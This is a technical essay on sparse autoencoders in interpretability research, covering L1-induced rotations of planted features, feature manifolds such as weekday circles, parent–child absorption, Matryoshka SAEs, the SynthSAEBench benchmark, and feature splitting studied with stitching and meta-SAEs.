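The first commenter's argument fails on the second data set. With independent amplitudes, the activations evenly fill a square whose sides are parallel to the planted axes. Plotting the activations, which the commenter suggested as a way to confirm that they show no preferred basis, would therefore reveal the axes. ICA could also recover them from the data, because the square is the same as in the earlier example of two uniform sources. One can still generate these data from the diagonals, as Anders granted, but only by making the two diagonal amplitudes depend on each other.

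The SAE's loss is nevertheless lower on the diagonals. The larger of two independent uniform amplitudes averages 2/3, which gives an expected L1 of 0.943, against 1 on the planted axes. For axes turned by any angle θ up to 45 degrees, it is

(2/3) cos θ + 1/(3 cos θ)

and this is lowest at exactly 45 degrees. The planted basis is thus determined by the data but suboptimal for the SAE. Anders and colleagues were right that the L1 penalty was responsible, and their lowest-loss runs had the diagonal atoms that the formula predicts. Longer or better training would only have brought the remaining runs closer to the diagonals.

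The second commenter's appeal to principal components is mistaken for both data sets. In each, the two planted coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1/3, so every direction has variance 1/3 and none is a principal component more than any other. The argument about smaller activations is correct and does not need the principal components.

The diagonals lower the expected L1 by 29% in the first data set and by only 6% in the second, yet the SAEs recovered them more reliably in the second. The size of the reduction cannot explain this, so the reason must lie somewhere in the training.

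### Other amplitudes

The diagonals win here because the amplitudes are uniform. Other distributions give other results:

| Amplitudes on an input | Expected L1, planted axes | Expected L1, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, equal | 1 | 0.707 |
| Uniform, independent | 1 | 0.943 |
| Gaussian, independent | 1.596 | 1.596 |
| Laplace, independent | 2 | 2.121 |

In the last two rows, each coordinate of the activation follows either a standard Gaussian distribution or a Laplace distribution of scale 1. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. With Gaussian amplitudes, the planted and rotated axes have equal penalties at every angle, because independent Gaussians with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation. The planted axes have the lower penalty when the amplitudes are Laplace.

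The pattern in the last three rows comes from the ratio of a coordinate's average absolute value to its standard deviation, which is 0.866 for the uniform distribution, 0.798 for the Gaussian and 0.707 for the Laplace. Mixing two independent coordinates brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian, so the ratio moves towards 0.798. On the diagonals it is 0.816 in the uniform case and 0.750 in the Laplace case. Since rotation does not change the standard deviation here, mixing lowers the L1 penalty for uniform coordinates and raises it for Laplace ones. An L1 penalty can therefore recover the original axes, as ICA does, when the coefficients are heavy-tailed, but it selects the wrong axes when they are flat.

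Sparse features are closer to the Laplace case. Anders and colleagues tried a version in which 75% of inputs contain a single feature and only 25% contain a pair, with independent uniform amplitudes. An input with one feature of amplitude a has an L1 of a on the planted axes and 1.41a on the diagonals. Combining both kinds of input gives:

planted axes: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

diagonals: 0.75 × 0.707 + 0.25 × 0.943 = 0.766

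The planted axes now have a clearly lower penalty than the diagonals, provided that the toy network still stores each pair at opposite ends of an axis. They would still have the lower penalty with as few as 22% single-feature inputs. Returning diagonals on these data is a real failure, because the SAE has missed a better solution.

The results in the post fit this calculation fairly well. With single-feature inputs, some of the lowest-loss SAEs found the planted features, which had never happened when every input was a pair. But many SAEs still failed to find them, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty strength had a consistent effect. The post lists this result among its evidence that the L1 penalty causes composed features. If the storage is as assumed, the penalty discourages composed features, and training more likely stalled before reaching the optimum. Till suspected that this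 happened in all these experiments, and suggested that models with so few parameters get stuck more easily.

### The same score for three different outcomes

Perfectly diagonal atoms get the same score in all three experiments. Each planted feature is 45 degrees from its nearest atom, so MMCS is 0.707. One can match the four features to four different atoms at 45 degrees, so the MCC on directions is also 0.707. At a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, the SAE has recovered none of the four features.

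Yet a fixed linear map gets everything back. Let z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ be the activations of the latents whose atoms point at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. The planted coordinates are

horizontal: 0.71(z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄)

vertical: 0.71(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)

For the activation (0.6, −0.5), z₁ is 0.07, z₄ is 0.78 and the other two are zero. The formulas return a horizontal value of 0.6 and a vertical value of −0.5. x₁ is active when the horizontal value is positive, and x₂ is active when it is negative. The sign of the vertical value distinguishes y₁ from y₂ in the same way.

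So 0.707 can mean that the SAE found a better description than the planted one (equal amplitudes), that its loss favors the wrong axes (independent amplitudes), or that its training fell short (mostly single features). A score that compares whole planes would not distinguish these cases either, because it would be perfect in all three.

The linear map is also relevant to Anders's worry about language models. It is easy to write down here because the planted axes are known and two pairs of features happen to have as many combinations (four) as features. Ten words in ten contexts would have 20 features and 100 combinations, and an interpreter would have to work out which latents belong together without a planted answer to check against.

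### Features that have no axes

In the examples so far, somebody could at least name a pair of axes that deserved to be called the features. For some planes there is no such pair. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that separates the two situations. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

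- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The distribution is a mixture of two that do not overlap, one of which has b fixed at zero and so needs fewer dimensions.

Latitude and longitude are their example of the first condition, and breeds of dog, with one direction per breed, their example of the second.

In the LessWrong data, the axes that satisfy the definition depend on how the amplitudes are distributed. With independent uniform amplitudes, the coordinates along the planted axes are independent. With equal amplitudes, every activation lies on one of two diagonals, so the data are a mixture along the diagonals. A round Gaussian cloud is reducible along any axes. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible because they meet neither condition at any angle.

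Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two measurements. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band across the plane. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

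To look for such features, they grouped the atoms of existing SAEs by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two measurements. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they found days and months again. They checked about 2,000 groups there by hand and saw no other clear cases, so obvious circles may be rare, or this method may miss most of them.

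The models also use the circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then replaced the model's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. A plane taken from the SAE's atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the days. So the SAE had found a plane that matters to the computation, although no single atom represents "day of the week".

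### What an SAE does with a circle

Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. With ten latents, the atoms spread out around the circle, and only some were active on any one point. Because the points are evenly spread, the same arrangement of atoms rotated by a few degrees would fit them equally well. They then put two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Nearly every working atom lay in one plane or the other, and clustering the atoms recovered both circles.

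Suppose an experimenter had planted one of these circles as a cosine feature and a sine feature, as in the earlier circle example. If an SAE returns two perpendicular pairs of opposite atoms, its MMCS can be anything from 0.71 to 1, depending on how the random initialization rotated them. With ten evenly spaced atoms, some atom is always within 18 degrees of any given direction, so the score is at least 0.95. This high score is due to the number of atoms in the plane, and it is no evidence that the planted axes are special because any other pair of axes would also score at least 0.95.

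In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked how many latents an SAE will use to represent a feature manifold, which is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as a circle. On a circle of fixed radius, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty tiled the circle with latents that each covered an arc. Adding latents shortened the arcs and lowered the loss, which levelled off only after dozens of latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, the SAEs used at least 10,000 latents.

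A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much the L1 term gains from this. If each point on a circle of radius 1 uses its two nearest atoms, the average L1 with n evenly spaced atoms is

tan(π/n)/(π/n)

This is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. It cannot fall below 1, so most of the gain comes from the first few extra atoms.

The tiling disappeared when Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the center vary between 0.5 and 2. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably because the SAE had learned a set of axes with one atom for each end. The encoder may explain why. A latent needs a firing threshold to cover a short arc, but with a fixed threshold, the width of the arc depends on the distance. A latent with a threshold of 0.4 fires within 37 degrees of its direction at distance 0.5, and within 78 degrees at distance 2.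 Without thresholds, each latent fires on half the plane at any distance, and extra atoms no longer reduce the average L1.

Varying the distance from the origin does not give the plane any preferred axes. If all angles are equally likely, the average L1 norm on two perpendicular axes is 1.27 times the average distance, however the axes are rotated. The SAE learns four atoms that look like the planted answer in the LessWrong experiment, but their orientation depends on chance during training.

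Tiling also affects the rest of the dictionary, because latents used to tile a common circle are not available for rarer features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents discovers only 3 million features because a single manifold takes up most of the latents. They do not settle whether this happens in practice. Their best argument against it is that variation in feature strength stopped the tiling in their experiments, and real features seem to vary in strength. In GPT-2, for example, the circles of days and months vary in radius.

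Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, planted 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs on sparse sums of them. At a moderate k of about 4, a small fixed group of atoms spanned each shape's space. At higher k, many redundant atoms fired on every point. SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B resembled the high-k case, since reconstructing a shape took many more atoms than it had dimensions.

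They suggest that this could explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same activations. If several sets of axes or several tilings describe a shape equally well, two runs can return different atoms without either being wrong. Their results also count against using cosine similarity to find groups of atoms that describe the same shape, as Engels and colleagues did. In a test on colors, days and temperatures, similarity did not separate the atoms of the three shapes, while statistics on which latents fire together did. Atoms that span the same plane can be perpendicular, which makes their cosine similarity zero.

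### A circle or seven spokes

Whether the weekday plane has preferred directions depends on where the activations lie in it. Engels and colleagues noted that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, with few activations between them. As evidence for a continuous circle, they showed that in Mistral 7B "very early on Monday" shifts slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

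Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found little support for it. The time of day does shift the activation along the circle, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shift it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

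Activations from ordinary text did not fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced it with each of the other six. After they subtracted the average over the seven versions of each excerpt, the activations formed seven separate clusters. They also found that the model's later layers respond least to small changes near the seven days and most to changes between them, but they caution that researchers do not yet fully understand what low sensitivity indicates.

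Seven clusters are not symmetric under rotation, so some directions would fit the data better than others. With seven atoms, one per day, a point at distance 1 needs only one active latent, with an L1 of 1. With two perpendicular axes, it usually needs two, with an average L1 of about 1.27. An SAE with enough latents should therefore learn the individual days, and Bhalla and colleagues did find latents in Llama that respond to single days. "Seven features that exclude each other" and "one circular feature" can both describe this plane accurately. The first better explains where the activations lie, and the second better explains the calendar order of the days, which a list of seven separate features leaves out. Days are discrete, though, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous concept such as color would also break up into clusters.

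## Parent and child features, and absorption

Many concepts are nested, like "golden retriever" within "dog". When a child feature is active only when its parent is active, the data violate the conditions under which Nelson and colleagues proved that a sparse dictionary is unique. The data then have a second description that is sparser than the planted one, and SAEs tend to learn the sparser description.

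### A sparser pair of atoms

Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the parent and the child, and suppose that each feature has strength 1 whenever it is active. The activation is p when the parent is active alone and p + c when both are active. An SAE could learn p and c as its atoms, but it could also keep p and replace c with

a = (p + c)/√2

Since p + c = 1.414a, a single latent can now represent both features at once.

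| Activation | Code on p and c | L0 | L1 | Code on p and a | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| p + c | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1.414) | 1 | 1.414 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly. If the child is present in 40% of the parent's firings, the new atom lowers the average L0 over all the parent's firings from 1.4 to 1, and the average L1 from 1.4 to 1.17.

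The latent for a fires exactly when the child is present, so it detects the child perfectly, but its atom has absorbed the parent's direction and has a cosine similarity of only 0.707 with c. The latent for p has the right atom but doesn't fire when the child is present, so its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75.

These scores count the SAE's result as a mistake, even though an experimenter could have generated exactly the same data by planting p and a instead, as two features that never occur together. One cannot tell from the activations alone whether the planted features are "dog" and "golden retriever" or "dog of another breed" and "golden retriever", and sparsity favors the second pair.

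### When the strengths vary

The equivalence is exact only because the strengths are fixed. If the parent has strength 5 and the child strength 4, the activation is

5p + 4c = 1p + 5.66a

Now both dictionaries use two latents, so L0 no longer distinguishes them. L1 still does, since it is 9 for the planted atoms and 6.66 for the others. In the second dictionary, the parent's latent fires at 1 instead of 5. This error doesn't affect F1 because the latent still fires, but a score that correlates activations would detect it.

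If the child is stronger than the parent, p and a cannot reconstruct the activation exactly. For example, 4p + 5c equals 7.07a − 1p, but a ReLU latent cannot be negative. The best nonnegative code is 6.36a with the parent's latent off, which leaves a squared error of 0.5, or about 1% of the activation's squared length. With the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, this code has a lower loss than the planted one on that input when λ is above about 0.19.

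An SAE can avoid the error by turning the atom further towards c. Suppose the child is never more than r times as strong as the parent. The atom (p + rc)/√(1 + r²), together with p, then reconstructs every activation xp + yc exactly, and L1 is

x + y(√(1 + r²) − 1)/r

On the planted atoms, L1 is x + y. The factor that multiplies y in the formula is 0.41 for r = 1, 0.62 for r = 2 and 0.90 for r = 10. Because this factor is always below 1, absorption lowers L1 whenever the ratio has a limit, but the reduction shrinks as the limit rises. With no limit, the activations fill the whole quarter-plane between p and c. The only other pairs of atoms that can reconstruct all of them with non-negative codes are more than 90 degrees apart and have a higher L1. The planted atoms therefore have the lowest L1 among exact reconstructions, although a slightly tilted atom can still reduce the L1 penalty by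 more than it increases the reconstruction error.

### Absorption in toy SAEs

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and tested it on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with strength 1. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they fired independently. When one of the rarer features (the child) could fire only together with the common one (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's atom. The parent's latent then did not fire on the 20% of the parent's inputs that also contained the child. The SAE recovered the other two features in both cases.

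Their proof follows a path from the planted solution to the absorbed one. Add a share δ of the parent's direction to the child's atom, making it c + δp, and lower the parent's latent to 1 − δ on inputs with the child. Reconstruction stays exact for every δ between 0 and 1. When both features are active, Chanin and colleagues put L1 at 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. This lets the child's atom grow to a length of 1.414. If the atom must keep length 1, L1 is instead

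(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls from 2 to 1.414, so the reduction is smaller, but the conclusion still holds. L1 decreases along the whole path, so training can move from the planted solution to the absorbed one without raising the loss.

Absorption became partial in a variant where the parent's strength varied. When both features had strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent's latent switched off. These values imply that the child's atom was about 0.61p + 0.79c, so the SAE had turned it past the halfway direction, as the formula for r suggests.

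In another variant, 5% of the child's firings occurred without the parent. When both features were active, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, so these exceptions weakened absorption but did not prevent it.

Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The generator had 12 features, of which 2.14 were active on average, and the SAE could use only two latents per input. Absorbing the parent lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit.

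### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for evidence in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on it. They asked the model for the first letter of single-token words, trained linear probes to predict the letter, and used each probe's direction as a stand-in for the unknown parent feature.

One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" and predicted this with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most S-words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The atom for "short" had a cosine similarity of just 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect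 if the probe's direction was first removed from the atom.

This experiment shows that Gemma reads the first letter of "short" from the probe's direction. The SAE's description of the activation is still accurate, since an atom for "short" that includes the S direction describes it as well as separate atoms would. The case for a separate S feature depends on how later layers use the activation. If they read the same direction for "short" as for other S-words, an S latent that doesn't activate on "short" describes the computation poorly.

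To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's usual latents. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and affected the answer far more than any other latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably undercounts, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to a different position in the text.

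### Dorrell's optimality condition

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) studies absorption without planting features. He asks which features can appear in a dictionary at a local minimum of the loss. His analysis uses an L1 penalty, atoms of length 1 and the best non-negative code for each input, without the restrictions of an SAE's encoder.

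For two features, define

u₂ = z₂/mean(z₂) − 1

where z₂ is the activation of feature 2. This is −1 when feature 2 is off and positive when it is unusually active. If θ is the angle between the two atoms, then −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values that u₂ takes while feature 1 is off. The same must hold with the two features swapped. With more features, the vector of negative cosines must lie in the convex hull of the corresponding points, which is the smallest convex region that contains them.

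Suppose the parent is active on half of all inputs and the child on 20%. Whenever the parent is off, the child is off too, and u₂ is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two atoms must be identical, so perpendicular atoms fail. After absorption, the parent's latent fires on 30% of inputs and the child's on another 20%. While the parent's latent is off, the corresponding value for the child's latent ranges from −1 to 4, which includes −0.707, the negative of the cosine between p and a. The condition also holds with the two latents swapped, where the range is −1 to 2.33.

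Therefore, no optimal feature is active only when another feature is active. Absorption satisfies this rule by making the parent and child latents mutually exclusive. A related condition covers features that have no atom in the dictionary. If a dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the optimal "dog" atom leans towards the missing "labrador" direction. This distortion is related to the hedging seen in narrow dictionaries.

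Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE for GPT-2 by comparing about 14 million pairs of latents. He found no violations on the kind of web text used for training, but some on code and on French and German Wikipedia, most of them hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loanwords became active across French text in general, including whenever a certain grammatical latent fired.

The training objective rules out strict parent–child pairs among an SAE's latents, so their absence is weak evidence about the network. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A pair can meet them if the child fires without its parent on even one input, yet in the toy test with 5% exceptions, the SAE still absorbed part of the parent.

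### Matryoshka SAEs

One remedy is to change the objective so that absorption costs more than it saves. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested prefixes of the list at once. The reconstruction loss is

‖x − x̂_(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂_(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_(mₙ)‖²

where x̂_(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The earliest latents appear in every term, so they have to be useful without help from the later ones.

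In the example with 40% children and fixed strengths, the two prefixes are the first latent alone and both latents together. All averages are over the parent's firings. If the atoms are p and c in that order, the first latent alone leaves out c on 40% of those firings, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the atoms are p and a, the first latent is silent on the same 40% and leaves out all of p + c, which doubles the error to 0.8. With a first and p second, the first latent alone has an error of 0.6. The full dictionary has no error in any of these cases.

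Absorption still lowers L1. If the loss counts the penalty once for each prefix, the better absorbed order puts a first. Compared with the planted atoms, this order lowers the penalty by 0.67λ but adds 0.2 to the error, so the planted atoms have the lower loss when λ is below about 0.3. Under the ordinary loss, absorption gives the lower loss at any positive λ.

Still, the planted features do not exactly minimize the nested loss. On its own, the first latent would do best with an atom tilted 27 degrees from p towards c, because this atom also captures part of the child. The rest of the loss reduces the tilt but does not eliminate it.

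Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on a small tree of features in 20 dimensions, adapted from the toy model of Chanin and colleagues. An ordinary SAE absorbed parents into children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the planted ones. The comparison may be biased toward the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues tuned its penalty to reach the planted average of 1.23 active features, and they list this tuning only for that SAE. Absorption lowers the number of active latents, so tuning to the planted number itself discourages absorption.

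The results on Gemma-2-2B do not have this problem. With 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance, 70% against 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues expected the loss in reconstruction, since absorption is a way of describing activations with fewer latents. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the Matryoshka design also does not guarantee that different training runs will find the same features.

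### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* is the largest test of these designs on planted hierarchies. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active on an average input. Feature frequencies follow a power law from 40% down to 0.05%, and average strengths decline gradually from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each root has four children, each child has four children of its own, and each of those has four more. A tree thus contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, and all the trees together contain 10,880. For each input, the program works in several steps:

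- It decides which features fire, with weak correlations between them, and draws their strengths.
- It switches off every child whose parent is inactive.
- If several children of the same parent remain, it keeps one at random.
- It multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength, divided by the parent's average.

The program raises the initial firing probabilities of the children so that these steps leave their final frequencies roughly as intended.

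Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each on 200 million samples, at L0 values between 15 and 45. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly but had the best MCC on directions and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly to each other. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. Probes trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974, though only for the 4,096 most frequent features.

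The Matching Pursuit SAE, a design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. At each step it selects the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the remaining input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the planted directions overlapped more, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the data without learning the features.

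### What the ranking rewards

A Matryoshka SAE is built on the assumption that general features should have their own latents, and SynthSAEBench plants general features as separate directions. The SAE's prefixes contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three levels of the planted trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features. Matryoshka SAEs also performed best on deeper trees with two children per parent, so their lead does not depend on an exact match in sizes. But none of the reported variations removes the hierarchy.

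Korznikov and colleagues tested independent features and found no advantage for the Matryoshka design. It also had the lowest MMCS of the four designs they ran on SynthSAEBench. This does not directly contradict the ranking by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who used different scores and did not include plain TopK, but it means that the Matryoshka design's lead depends on more than the data.

The benchmark also has a sparser description than the planted one. Because siblings exclude each other, the active features in a tree always form a single chain from the root down. Each tree has 85 possible chains, one ending at each feature. A dictionary with one atom per chain would therefore be no larger than the planted dictionary, but would use one latent per active tree instead of up to four.

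This description is approximate because strengths vary, but the error is small because the last step of the program makes a child's strength proportional to its parent's. Strong and weak parents therefore give the same range of directions. For a root and its child, the published settings imply that one fixed atom misses only about 0.5% of their combined squared length. An SAE that learns such atoms would do well on its own objective but badly on the benchmark. Its score could also understate how well it detects the child. The benchmark pairs each latent with the most similar planted feature, and an atom for "dog plus golden retriever" can be slightly closer to "dog". The benchmark would then score a perfect detector of golden retrievers as a dog detector that misses every other breed.

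Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call imperfect recovery "the target problem", not a flaw in the test, and want methods that recover the planted features even with too few latents. They say SAE failures are commonly excused on the grounds that real networks may not represent concepts as linear directions. In the benchmark, the concepts are linear directions by construction, and the SAEs still fail. The probes' high scores support their position. The benchmark also reproduces a pattern from real language models, where Matryoshka SAEs isolate labeled concepts well despite weaker reconstruction.

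Neither point settles whether the planted features are the right answer. The probes learn from labels that already treat "dog" as one feature, and the tests on language models also use categories that people chose, such as first letters and professions. Sparsity alone favors the chains, so any method that recovers the trees needs a further assumption, as the nested loss does. That assumption suits a real network if its later layers use the parent's direction in the same way for every child. Gemma's handling of "short" suggests that they sometimes do.

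## Split and merged features

An SAE can make its codes sparser by learning atoms for combinations of features, such as "blue square", even when neither feature implies the other in the way that "golden retriever" implies "dog". The same data can then have a coarse description with few atoms and a fine one with many, so the number of features depends partly on the chosen resolution.

### Three shapes and three colours

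Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with an example that they credit to Lewis Smith. Every input shows a circle, a square or a triangle in red, green or blue. Suppose that the six features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that each has strength 1 when active. The activation for a blue square is then

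x = d_blue + d_square

One dictionary has the six planted atoms and uses two of them on every input. Another has an atom for each of the nine coloured shapes, such as (d_blue + d_square)/√2 for a blue square, and uses one per input. Both reconstruct the data exactly.

| | Six atoms | Nine atoms |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.414 |
| Bits needed to name the active atoms | log₂3 + log₂3 = 3.17 | log₂9 = 3.17 |

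The last row assumes that all nine combinations are equally common. Sparsity favours the nine atoms, but specifying a colour and a shape takes exactly as much information as specifying one of the nine coloured shapes. Even the six atoms are not fully determined here, because adding the same vector to all three colours and subtracting it from all three shapes leaves every activation unchanged.

The nine atoms both split and merge the planted features, since three atoms share "blue" and each atom combines a colour with a shape. Every pair atom has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with its colour and with its shape, and 0 with the other four features, so MMCS is 0.707. One can also match the six features to six different pair atoms, so the MCC on directions is 0.707 too. Both scores would also be 0.707 if an experimenter planted the nine coloured shapes and an SAE returned the six separate features.

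The two descriptions need the same number of bits only while the strengths are fixed. Suppose the colour's strength a and the shape's strength b vary separately. A pair atom contributes equal amounts of colour and shape, so using one leaves a squared error of (a − b)²/2. If a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this averages 12.5% of the activations' squared length. Activating more of the nine atoms cannot remove the error, since each has the same balance of colour and shape. The six planted atoms reconstruct everything exactly, so they are the better description when the strengths vary.

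### Splitting in wider dictionaries

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported the same kind of choice in a language model. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In larger SAEs, single latents split into families of more specific ones, a pattern they called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

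They conjectured that the finest features are the real ones and lie close together, so a small SAE has to represent several as one. Till's argument about green circles and red triangles implies instead that many split features are combinations of coarser ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides some evidence for his view. It compared SAEs for GPT-2 with reference features obtained by supervised learning. On a task about identifying people in a sentence, binary features split into many smaller ones with no clear interpretation.

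Dorrell shows that an L1 penalty favours splitting whenever spare atoms are available. If two different atoms w₁ and w₂ reconstruct a data point with activations z₁ and z₂, the triangle inequality gives

‖z₁w₁ + z₂w₂‖ < z₁ + z₂

A single atom pointing at the reconstructed point can replace the two atoms that combine to produce it, with a lower L1 penalty. If the number of atoms is unlimited, a dictionary with one atom per data point reaches the lowest possible loss.

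One atom can represent all the points on a ray, a half-line that starts at the SAE's offset, so fewer atoms are enough if many points lie on the same ray. When the penalty is close to zero, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ‖z‖₁, and on that scale, points within λ of the offset need no atom. When he trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points that formed a cross, only four latents became active, one for each arm.

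With fixed strengths, the coloured shapes lie on nine rays, so splitting stops at nine atoms. If the strengths vary separately, each combination fills a region with infinitely many rays, and the L1 penalty would keep favouring finer atoms. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than data points, so Dorrell's result shows that the penalty favours splitting as a dictionary widens, but not how far a given SAE will split its features.

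### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs of any size find a *canonical* set of features, one that is unique and complete and whose features cannot be divided further. They tested completeness with a method called stitching, using eight GPT-2 SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Stitching inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent is novel, because it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the shortcut is to call a latent novel if its atom has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE.

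By this rule, 657 latents in the 1,536-latent SAE were novel compared with the 768-latent one. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The remaining latents could replace groups of similar latents in the smaller SAE, and these swaps almost always lowered L0. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

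The threshold makes the count of novel latents approximate. A combination of two equally strong perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just high enough not to be labeled novel. A combination of three has a similarity of 0.577 with each and would be labeled novel, even if the smaller SAE could already represent it. Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. But the drop in error does not depend on the labels, and it shows that the smaller SAE was missing something.

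A *meta-SAE* is an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE to test whether its latents can be divided further. One meta-SAE with 2,304 latents was trained on the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2, and used an average of four latents per atom. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the parts of one atom and asked which of five SAE latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, while random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The meta-SAE's own atoms resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with their nearest counterparts from that SAE made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse.

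These results show that many fine features are partly combinations of coarser ones, but the other 45% of the variance could contain information that the coarse features lack. The breakdown also depends on the meta-SAE's settings. A meta-SAE trained on the nine coloured-shape atoms could rebuild them from six parts with two active latents, but would need nine parts with one active latent. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a forum post on the method, does not claim to have found the true atoms.

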